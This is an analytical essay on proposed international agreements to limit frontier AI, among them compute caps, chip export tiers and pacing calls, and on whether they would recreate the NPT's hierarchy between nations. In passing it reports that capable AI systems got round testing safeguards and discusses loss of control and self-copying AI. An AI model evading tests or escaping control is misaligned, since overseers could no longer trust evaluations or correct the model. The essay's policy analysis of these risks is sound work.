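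Most proposals limit training compute, because officials can estimate it before a model exists. But researchers keep learning to get more out of each operation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) would achieve in three years what takes 27 times as much compute today. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, even one below the level that developers commonly use.

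Inspectors can count chips much as they count warheads, but chips go out of date within a few years. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this makes them hard to stockpile. A state that can't buy more chips therefore falls further behind each year, unlike a state that can't make more warheads, which keeps the arsenal it has.

A ban on research would slow the gains in efficiency, but researchers would keep what they already know, including methods that leading companies have never published. Checking compliance would require monitoring people. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, whom American and Chinese officials could interview.

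A capability freeze would limit dangerous abilities directly. Finke suggests it might forbid, for example, AI systems that can copy themselves without help or do a large part of today's mental work. It would disadvantage latecomers less than a compute cap, since a country that is behind could build up to the permitted level while the leaders could not go beyond it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Finke adds that nobody has defined capability thresholds that a determined developer could not evade.

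### The proposals

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American research group, expects that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Finke keeps the treaty's compute cap but adds an expiry date. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" offering advanced chips to states that accept safety rules. The US government's rule of January 2025 rationed chips by country. In 2026, employees of AI companies and American lawmakers called for ways to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the most advanced development.

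| | One rule for all? | Who keeps what they have | Who decides | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Same cap, unequal powers | Owners keep old models and chips, under inspection | United States and China, by consensus | No date |
| Finke's version | Same cap | Existing systems probably stay in use | The parties | 5 years, or 7 if they extend it |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Same conditions for every buyer | Chip-making states keep their industry | An agency, probably of US allies | No date, but states can qualify later |
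| US rule of 2025 | Three tiers | United States and 18 partners, without limit | US government | No date for the tiers; withdrawn within months |
| Calls to pace the frontier | Aimed at the leaders | Developers keep their models | Not settled | When safety work catches up |

### One cap and two governments in charge

The MIRI draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in every member state. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025 and would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the rules would affect few hobbyists.

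The United States and China would obey the same cap as Kenya and admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. Both duties go beyond what the NPT requires of its weapon states. Before any run in the monitored band could start, an American and a Chinese inspector would each have to approve it in writing at the site. A company in California would need a Chinese inspector's signature. A university in São Paulo would need both signatures, but no Brazilian inspector could block runs in California or Beijing.

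The agreement would also be run unequally. Its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. The council would appoint the head of the technical staff, and only it could adopt amendments. It could also order an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours. Because this requires consensus, the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory, but India could not veto an inspection of Indian territory. The United States and China would still watch each other with satellites and spies, which the draft explicitly allows.

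The other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Under the NPT, by contrast, an amendment needs a majority of all the parties as well as the consent of the five nuclear-weapon states. Scher and colleagues model their council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members drawn from every region, but they want a small council that can change the rules quickly. The membership is not fixed, and they expect states to negotiate for seats according to their bargaining strength.

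Under the draft, members could normally sell chips to one another, but each sale of chip-making equipment would need the council's consent. The stricter rule for equipment makes sense because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Its effect would resemble President Bush's 2004 plan for uranium enrichment, because countries that already make chips would keep their plants and the others would need permission to buy the equipment. The council could also limit how many chips the world produces each year, but the draft has no formula for dividing them between countries.

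### What a cap of 10²⁴ would leave in place

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to the figure Belfield uses. An outside estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶. These figures would put GPT-4 at about 20 times the MIRI cap and Grok 4 at about 500 times.

Neither company would have to delete its model. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that already exceeded the cap in mid-2025. In their commentary on the draft, they expect existing services such as ChatGPT to keep running on monitored chips. But the draft would stop owners from improving old models much. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training" and limits it to 10²³ FLOP, which is 0.5 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4 and 0.02 per cent of that used to train Grok 4.

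A company in Indonesia that had trained nothing before the agreement could train a new model with at most a 500th of Grok 4's compute. xAI would face the same limit on new models but would still have Grok 4. Similarly, Trivedi's common ban on manufacture would have stopped every state from making new warheads but left the nuclear powers with the ones they already had.

The ratio of 500 overstates the difference in ability, because each improvement requires multiplying the compute used to train a model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of GPT-4's total, and Scher and colleagues place it near the state of the art in August 2025. A new model under the cap could therefore be better than GPT-4. It would probably still be worse than the largest models that companies trained just before the agreement with the same recent methods and far more compute.

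Published weights narrow the gap further. Some developers let anyone download their models, while no government has made its warheads available to everyone. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both exceed the cap, and a government that has never trained a model can use either. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, took far more, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its weights fill about 810 gigabytes in a common format. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so their owner could run the model without crossing the draft's limit on unmonitored chips.

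Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could prevent people from using weights that are already public. The Indonesian company would therefore start from the best model published before the agreement. But no developer could publish a new model above the cap, and the best private models would stay with their owners. Under the draft, parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. The preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but no article obliges a company to serve foreign customers. The NPT went further on paper, since Article IV commits the parties to exchange peaceful nuclear technology.

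Published weights make the freeze fairer but could make it less safe. If a dangerous model were already public, a ban on new training would come too late. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that inspectors would then have to monitor even small groups of chips able to run such a model. Scher and colleagues likewise warn that once dangerous systems exist, governments would need to control the running of models as well as their training. Under such controls, a country that depended on published models might lose access to them, while a few monitored data centres kept running private ones.

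The MIRI draft also has a cutoff date, the day it enters into force. The NPT's drafters chose a date 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. The MIRI draft would let every model finished before its cutoff stay in use, so companies that expected the agreement would have a strong reason to finish their largest training runs first. The talks might then widen the gap that the cap would preserve. An earlier cutoff, or a temporary limit during the negotiations, would remove that incentive.

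Much also depends on the level of the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify one:

| Cap on a training run | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | 20 times the cap | 500 times the cap |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (one proposal) | Twice the cap | 50 times the cap |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two proposals) | A fiftieth of the cap | Half the cap |

Under a cap of 10²⁷, any country could lawfully train a rival to Grok 4. Few could afford a run that large, which by MIRI's figures would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly four months. A high cap therefore preserves the existing order less through law and more through cost. It also gives less protection, so MIRI, which fears extinction, chose the lowest figure.

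### How long a cap would last

The MIRI draft is of unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have a record, over several years, of keeping AI systems under control and experts agree that the methods work, which they think could take decades. These conditions appear in their explanation of the plan but not in the treaty text, so they would not be binding. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could keep the cap in place even if every other party wanted to lift it.

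Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. Afterwards, other members could still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The withdrawal clause makes no exception for the United States or China, but it is hard to see who would enforce it against either.

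Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit safely. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Governments that want to keep the limit would therefore have to persuade the others, whereas under the MIRI draft, a government that wants to relax it has to persuade Washington and Beijing. Finke's version would be much safer for a state that feared a permanent lower rank.

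Finke notes that if companies expect the limit to expire, they can spend its last years preparing for a burst of development. He also suggests that if unanimity proves impossible, the agreement could name a subset of signatories whose consent is enough to move to the next phase. That might prevent one small state from blocking a change, but it could recreate the MIRI council, depending on who was in the subset.

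Growth in the number of chips may also limit how long a pause can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries that monitor each other. As compute grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the two have reason to cooperate for only about 19 months, or about 32 if they also do matched safety research that each can verify and halve the cost of monitoring. Those figures depend on the numbers he chose, but compute growth may explain why the MIRI draft limits chip production as well as training. Finke's five years could also prove optimistic if the stock of chips kept growing.

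### Chips in exchange for commitments

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let only states that regulate AI companies buy large numbers of the most advanced chips, but it would not cap anything. National rules would require companies to report their largest training runs, accept outside tests and, in time, seek approval in advance. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that governments apply these rules.

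He calls this an NPT for AI, but he borrows the treaty's export rule in Article III, under which suppliers sell nuclear material only where inspectors have access, and not its division of states into two classes by date. Any state could qualify by what it does now, and one that failed could try again. This is close to the published general conditions that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not set when it exempted India in 2008.

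The conditions would be less equal in practice. A handful of places, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, control the production of these chips. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because the agreement needs only a few active members. But the penalty for breaking the rules is losing access to chips, and the United States would be much harder to cut off than Saudi Arabia.

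Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of China's rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing export controls and fears of spying. He argues that China would still be better off than under a plain export ban, since it could regain access by proving that it complied. It is hard to see how China could prove this to an agency that had excluded it. His last proposal is for the United States and its allies to carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. This would put a single project at the top of the hierarchy, and countries could not join it through good conduct alone.

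Belfield's scheme and MIRI's also differ in how soon governments could start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology, finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as meters inside chips that record how owners use them. MIRI would at first use on-site inspectors or switch off chips that nobody could check. Belfield could begin with a register of chip sales and add the technology later.

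### Three tiers, and what replaced them

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department published a rule that divided the world into three tiers for the export of advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced almost no limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Each of the remaining countries, well over a hundred, could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. This middle tier included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and Poland.

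Of all the proposals, this one had the most explicit hierarchy. The American government ranked states by its own judgement of their reliability, rather than by a past act, as in Article IX of the NPT, or by their safety record. It left Poland, a NATO member, out of the top group. No other country had a vote. Washington could move a country up without amending a treaty, but it could abandon the whole scheme just as easily. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

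The ranking outlasted the rule. The new administration negotiated chip sales country by country, including with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and kept limits on China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the best that China could buy under licence, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On 16 November, the Commerce Department had released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits by using data centres in other countries.

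The day before, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng 2026, Epoch Times) lists India among them. The declaration sets no quotas or end date and does not name China. India had been in the middle tier less than two years earlier. As with its 2008 nuclear exemption, India moved up without any general rule that other countries could use.

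### Slowing only the leaders

The 2026 calls to pace the frontier start instead with the companies that are ahead. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked Washington to back international work on the technical and legal means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter asks for a way to slow development but does not specify who should use it or how much they should slow development.

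The sponsors of three American state AI safety laws went further. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, they called on all leading developers to set up a "mutually agreed" pacing framework immediately and keep to it until work on safety had clearly overtaken the race for more capable systems. This is a loose end condition, but the published passage does not specify who would judge when the developers had met it. The companies would write the rule, and governments and people elsewhere would have no formal part in it.

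The proposed agreements would restrict the leading AI companies and leave a company in Brazil or India free to catch up. The NPT's ban on acquisition instead restricts states that don't have nuclear weapons. This difference may be why the idea is difficult to carry out, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no single company thinks it can risk slowing down alone.

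A rule that binds only the leaders might still leave them in front. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work, for example by studying published methods and training on the output of American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. The article concludes that limits on American companies' compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding finished models back for longer might widen it.

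In Gan's model, a follower gains less by copying as it gets closer, so a leader that pauses also stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. Both results depend on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying, which is hard to measure. A country that found better methods of its own could overtake a paused leader sooner than either result implies.

Access to chips also affects who could catch up. If American companies slowed down while Washington kept restricting sales to China, Chinese developers would have to close the gap with the H200s they could buy and the chips they could make. Bessent said in November that China's chip industry was probably many years behind. He has a motive to say so, but if he is right, a slowdown among the leaders would not by itself give China a fair chance to catch up. By Bessent's account, the agreement that Trump and Xi had just reached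 requires a human to be involved in any decision to launch a major military operation and does not address the competition over AI.

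## Whether an AI freeze would draw the same charge

No country has yet had to accept a lower rank under an AI freeze, so nobody knows how governments would react to one. One view is that a freeze would repeat the NPT's hierarchy, in a technology that poor countries need far more than bombs. Another is that it would not, because it would limit the countries that lead in AI. The answer may depend on the freeze's terms.

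### Why it would

A freeze would write the distribution of AI on one day into law, as Article IX did with nuclear weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. A limit on new chips would fix those shares, and a limit on training would leave the strongest models with the companies that had already trained them.

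Trivedi told the Geneva committee in 1967 that countries could tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid but not one that held back their economies. The NPT tries to separate the two by barring non-nuclear states from acquiring the bomb while promising them help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could hardly separate them, because the same model can help a hospital's doctors and help someone attack the hospital's computers, and a compute cap restricts both uses. An AI freeze would therefore hold back economies too, which Trivedi said countries could not tolerate.

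More is also at stake for development with AI than with nuclear explosives. People everywhere use AI, whereas nobody now digs canals with the nuclear explosives that India defended in 1967. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports a forecast that AI could add 1.2 trillion dollars to Africa's economy by 2030, about 6 per cent of its output. A United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that AI may worsen global inequalities, according to The News International's *UN issues stark warning as rapid AI growth may worsen global inequality* (2026).

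A freeze would also give a short lead the force of law. If Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, as ChinaTalk estimated, a freeze would keep them behind while it lasted. Araujo Castro complained in 1971 that the great powers were freezing the distribution of power at a moment that suited them. The leaders in AI could time a freeze to their advantage much more precisely.

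The argument about development is weaker than it seems. The African forecast concerns the use of AI, and a cap on training would not stop a clinic in Kenya from using existing models. Brookings notes that developers in poorer countries also tend to build small models for particular tasks. InkubaLM, for example, covers Swahili, Zulu and other African languages and should need far less compute than even the lowest proposed cap allows. Poorer countries would lose whatever more capable systems might have brought, perhaps new medicines, but so would rich countries.

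The charge is much stronger against a freeze that also rationed chips or restricted the use of models, because a clinic using AI would then depend on a foreign supplier's permission.

### Why it would not

A compute cap would first restrict the leading AI developers, whereas the NPT restricted the states that did not have nuclear weapons. Under the MIRI draft, the American companies whose largest training runs are hundreds of times above the limit would have to stop training at that scale, while a university in Nairobi would not have to give up any work it had planned.

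Some of the people asking for a limit on AI would be bound by it themselves, whereas in 1967 the superpowers were asking other countries to accept a limit. According to Fortune, the signatories of the July letter on pacing included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

This is good evidence that the leaders would lose something, but it does not show that they would be worse off overall. A company that is ahead gives up its next model but gains protection from anyone who might have overtaken it.

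The danger of AI also differs from that of nuclear weapons. When Singh asked why deterrence should not work in India if it works in the West, he could assume that a government controls its own bombs. People who fear superintelligent AI expect its makers to lose control of it. An uncontrollable system would give India no security, so a ban would deny it nothing of value. Poor countries might gain the most from a ban, because they would suffer the consequences of an accident without having had any say in the risk.

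The strength of this reply depends on how likely such a loss of control is. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in September that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10 per cent. A government that believes Hubinger should accept quite unfair terms if no others are on offer. But if the chance is tiny, it would be giving up growth for protection it hardly needs.

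AI can also be dangerous while under control. A state with better tools for breaking into computers can use them against a state without them. In that case AI does resemble the bomb, because it protects its owner and threatens others. Singh's question would fairly apply to a freeze that dealt with this danger by leaving the tools with the states that already have them.

### Why it might depend on the terms

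Two agreements with the same compute cap could differ greatly in how they treat countries. One might let owners keep their existing models, leave every decision to Washington and Beijing, and make the cap permanent. The other might give every party a vote, require owners to open their existing models to foreign users, and end the cap after five years unless the parties renew it.

The history of the NPT supports this answer, because several of its critics, including Trivedi and the South African government, wanted restraint. Their complaints were about which states were exempt from the rule, how long it would last and what the exempt states owed in return. Negotiators can address all three points better in an AI agreement.

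Equal rules are not always enough to avoid the charge, however. India refused the test ban in 1996, although it applied to every state, because the weapon states had already done their testing. An equal cap on compute would still take effect when some countries had thousands of times more chips than others. The leading countries may also refuse the fairest terms. Trivedi's common ban on manufacture faced the same obstacle, and the leading countries' recent statements suggest that it remains.

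### What governments have said

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders met in New Delhi and unanimously adopted a 140-point declaration on 12 September 2026, according to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026). They asked for wider access to AI resources, and for safety and reliability, to secure a "just, fair, equitable and prosperous future" for all countries, especially those of the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes this passage. They also wanted a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem".

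In the quoted passages, the leaders complain about access, a position close to the one developing countries took on civil nuclear technology. They neither support nor oppose a slowdown, and they were unlikely to have been responding to Amodei's essay calling for one, which he published at about the same time.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi used stronger language at the summit, saying that a "pyramid of privilege" should become a "platform of partnership" and that the Global South must move from "rule-taker" to "rule-shaper" (allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026)). He was speaking of global institutions in general, including the Security Council. He also warned against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" (Dash's *BRICS Summit 2026* (2026)). President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa was more specific, proposing a BRICS mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI (ITWeb's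 *Balancing the AI revolution* (2026)).

On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint call in New York on frontier AI models, the most capable ones. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they warned that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

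Twenty countries and the European Union backed the call for control of frontier AI at its launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission by the next day. *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) lists endorsers including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, Ireland and South Africa, but not India or any of the five nuclear-weapon states. *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian-language report by Mesazhi, says Japan and South Korea were also absent.

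The Straits Times notes that the signatories did not ask for a slowdown. Their call is not binding and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). South Africa's signature shows that a government with unusual standing to complain of apartheid is willing to consider international control of AI, as it was for nuclear weapons, but this does not mean it would accept a freeze.

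The signatories also promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. But they asked governments to ensure access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", which would help Kenya judge an American model but would not give it the model or the chips to run one. Article IV of the NPT, by contrast, promises equipment as well.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved, according to the Greek news report *AI* (enikos.gr). The comparison is awkward for anyone worried about hierarchy, because IAEA inspections apply unequally to the NPT's two classes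 of states.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September that the United States opposed any centralised international control of AI, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express. Days later, Trump announced a voluntary accord under which American companies would monitor their own models and hire outside auditors.

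China's government also dismissed the case for a slowdown. Its foreign ministry called the warnings in Amodei's essay "fear-mongering", according to *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*, an Indian Express article by a former Indian ambassador to China. This second-hand account is the fullest of the government's reaction to the essay. At the White House that month, President Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control, which commits China to very little.

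Chinese state media went further than the ministry. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War script" in which America would widen its lead by restricting China and then negotiate a mutual slowdown from a position of strength. Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet affiliated with China's state television, accused Anthropic of using "safety" to take control of writing the rules.

This is the charge of a frozen hierarchy, made by China, the country in second place. Part of it is accurate, since Washington does restrict chip sales to China, and a slowdown now would start with American companies ahead. But the plan depends on an American government that wants a slowdown, and Trump has called the case for one a "hoax". China would also share control under a proposal like MIRI's, so its position would be closer to Japan's under the naval ratio than to that of Kenya or Indonesia, which would be outside the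 council.

In 1968 the two superpowers wrote a restriction and pressed other states to accept it, whereas in 2026 the two leading AI powers are refusing restrictions that smaller states propose. The smaller states' immediate complaint is therefore that nobody restrains the leaders, and there is no freeze yet for them to object to.

India's absence from the call is harder to interpret and may not be a protest. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think wider adoption of AI and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than the frontier, where it has no leading company.

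### What columnists have said

Indian newspapers have made the argument about hierarchy more directly than Indian officials. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, wrote that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead. Without wider access, public computing and systems in local languages, a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". MK still supports a temporary pause with outside inspectors and a fixed review date. He wants India to open talks on one, and he criticises the BRICS leaders for offering no restraint on frontier development.

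The former ambassador fears that Washington and Beijing will settle the rules on dangerous AI between themselves. He cites the nuclear order as a warning that when the strongest states agree to lower their own risks, the result can be "discriminatory controls on others". He still wants India to welcome any step by the two governments that reduces risk, provided that the resulting norms are multilateral.

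He also recalls that in June 2026 foreign users briefly lost access to the top American models. A freeze did not cause this, so countries without leading companies are already exposed to such cut-offs. But a freeze could increase their exposure, because a country that lost access could not lawfully train a replacement. Ahmadinejad made the same complaint about nuclear fuel in 2005.

The other column in The Indian Express, by a defence and technology adviser, suggests that India should join any open framework but accept oversight only in return for fair access to compute and models. In *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026), Ajay Kumar argues that governments must deal with two risks, superintelligence and its concentration in two countries. An agreement run by those two countries might reduce the risk from superintelligence by making its concentration permanent.

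*Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide*, a June 2026 column in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, described the world technology economy as formalising a "rigid, permanent hierarchy". It was about data centres and energy, and appeared before the calls for a slowdown. It overstates the gap in AI use, claiming that working-age people in rich countries use AI at more than double the rate of those in poorer ones. The Microsoft figures that Brookings cites are 24.7 and 14.1 per cent, a ratio of about 1.75.

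Hardly anyone seems to have applied the word "apartheid" to AI agreements. Officials spoke of access and gaps, while columnists wrote of hierarchy and discrimination. An earlier essay, E-International Relations' *Tech Imperialism Reloaded* (2025), proposed "AI colonialism" for an economy in which poor countries supply cheap labour and minerals while rich ones take the profits. Explicit comparisons with the NPT also seem to have been rare in AI diplomacy up to December 2026, and the leaders behind the September call chose the IAEA as their comparison instead. However, a remark in a committee can go unnoticed for years, as the uncertainty over who first said "atomic apartheid" shows.

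The rarity is unsurprising because "apartheid" suits a written, permanent rule better than an ordinary difference in wealth, and governments have not written such a rule for AI. The American export tiers came closest, but the Trump administration withdrew them within four months.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard to detect, and that private organisations do much of the research. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because failed nuclear policies can serve as warnings.

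Unlike warheads, published AI models can spread to anyone with a computer. The former ambassador reports that developers have made more than 150,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model family with public weights. Models also quickly become cheaper to run. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system about as good as GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in two years. A freeze would therefore do little to keep existing abilities from latecomers, which would weaken the charge of apartheid.

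Copying makes the use of AI more equal, but not control over it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, stresses that a country can run someone else's model cheaply without having learned to train its own. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres that offer the specialised chips. A country that relies on copies also depends on a foreign company continuing to publish its models, and the MIRI draft would forbid publishing new models above its cap.

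A cutoff date for AI would be more arbitrary than the one in Article IX because leads in AI are shorter. France had been a nuclear power for nearly seven years by the Article IX cutoff of January 1, 1967, but the leading AI company could fall to third within months if no treaty froze its position. A freeze would take away latecomers' chance to overtake the leaders.

That argument assumes leads would stay short. If AI systems begin to do most of the research that improves them, the leading company might gain a permanent advantage, and a freeze might be the latecomers' last chance to stay close behind. Someone concerned with equality could therefore support a freeze if they expect this, but would oppose it if they expect AI to keep spreading as it has.

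Companies, rather than governments, own most of the leading AI systems, and people in Lagos can often use the same model as people in Chicago. Nigerians do not benefit from American warheads in this way. The claim to equality would also have to change, because nobody thinks every company has a right to be as large as its rivals. The nuclear charge treated governments as the victims. The charge against an AI freeze need not, because the grievance belongs to people who lose access to something useful, as well as to governments that cannot protect them from losing it.

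But the companies are subject to the governments of the countries where they operate. If Washington can interrupt a company's foreign sales, rules that treat companies differently also treat states differently. A treaty would also have to bind the companies through national law, so its fairness would depend on how strictly two governments enforced it against their own most valuable firms.

The 1946 Baruch Plan may be a closer parallel to an AI freeze than the NPT. Under this American proposal, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. They conclude that rivals cannot be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks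 in one nation's technological advantage. Global Times made a very similar argument about Amodei's essay.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China do not yet agree that AI poses a comparable danger to them both. If they did, the nuclear precedent suggests they would first reach an agreement with each other and then present it to other states.

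### Terms that would answer the charge, and their cost in safety

The complaints about the NPT suggest clauses for an AI agreement, several of which have precedents in the treaties on chemical weapons and ozone:

| Term | What a clause might require | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Duties with dates | Owners retire models above the cap in stages, by fixed years | The leaders owe nothing definite |
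| Expiry unless renewed | Five-year terms, each needing a new vote | The ranking is permanent |
| Entry by criteria | Any developer that passes published safety tests may exceed the cap, and old models must pass them too | A past date decides who belongs |
| Shared votes | Changes need a majority of all parties and a majority of those with large chip clusters | Two governments decide |
| Shared access | Cheap use of the permitted models, with no cut-off for parties that comply | Countries without AI companies depend on favours |

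Retiring the largest models would remove some dangerous systems, but those models may also be the best tools for safety research and for defending computers against someone who breaks the agreement. Inspectors would find retirement much harder to check than the destruction of nerve gas, because a model is a file and its owner could hide a copy. Only honest owners would then lose their strongest systems.

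Deadlines are better suited to things governments can do themselves, such as admitting inspectors or paying into a fund, than to scientific results. If governments promised to raise the cap by a certain year, officials facing the deadline would be tempted to accept weak evidence that the next models were safe.

The most obvious risk of an expiry date is that the limit could end before anyone knows how to control stronger systems. Finke's worry about companies preparing for a burst of development also applies. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, takes the opposite approach. It calls for a ban on superintelligence that is "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support. That protects safety better, but the statement does not name anyone to judge whether the conditions are met, so the ban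 could last as long as its strongest supporters wished.

An expiry clause might also help latecomers less than they expect. If the NPT had lapsed in 1995, a non-weapon state's neighbours would have been free to arm. The end of a compute cap would first benefit the companies with three-quarters of the world's computing performance. A country like Brazil might do better under a cap that rose slowly for everyone, since it could build up to each new level while the leaders waited.

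If entry depended on criteria, developers would be judged on their conduct rather than their history, and the owners of old models would have to qualify like everyone else. More developers would also work near the frontier, so an accident or theft could happen in more places. Hatz summarises a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. The tests would also have to work, and the signatories of the September call were worried because AI systems had got round testing safeguards. Until someone writes a test that a dangerous system cannot pass, an honest criterion would admit nobody. That would treat new models equally, but the old ones would fail too, and their owners would have to switch them off.

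Shared votes would slow decisions. The adviser in The Indian Express recalls that a group of government experts on computer security first met at the UN in 2004 but didn't produce its eleven voluntary norms until 2015. The next round, in 2016 and 2017, ended in deadlock. The NPT's review conferences have had similar trouble. An AI agreement could reduce the delay by letting a small council tighten the rules or stop a training run at once, while requiring the wider vote to confirm the order within a few months. That would still leave a small council, and somebody would have to choose its members.

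The double majority in the table would also leave the leaders with a veto. If only the United States and China had large clusters, either could still block a change. But the two together could not change the rules without other states' support, as they could under MIRI's draft.

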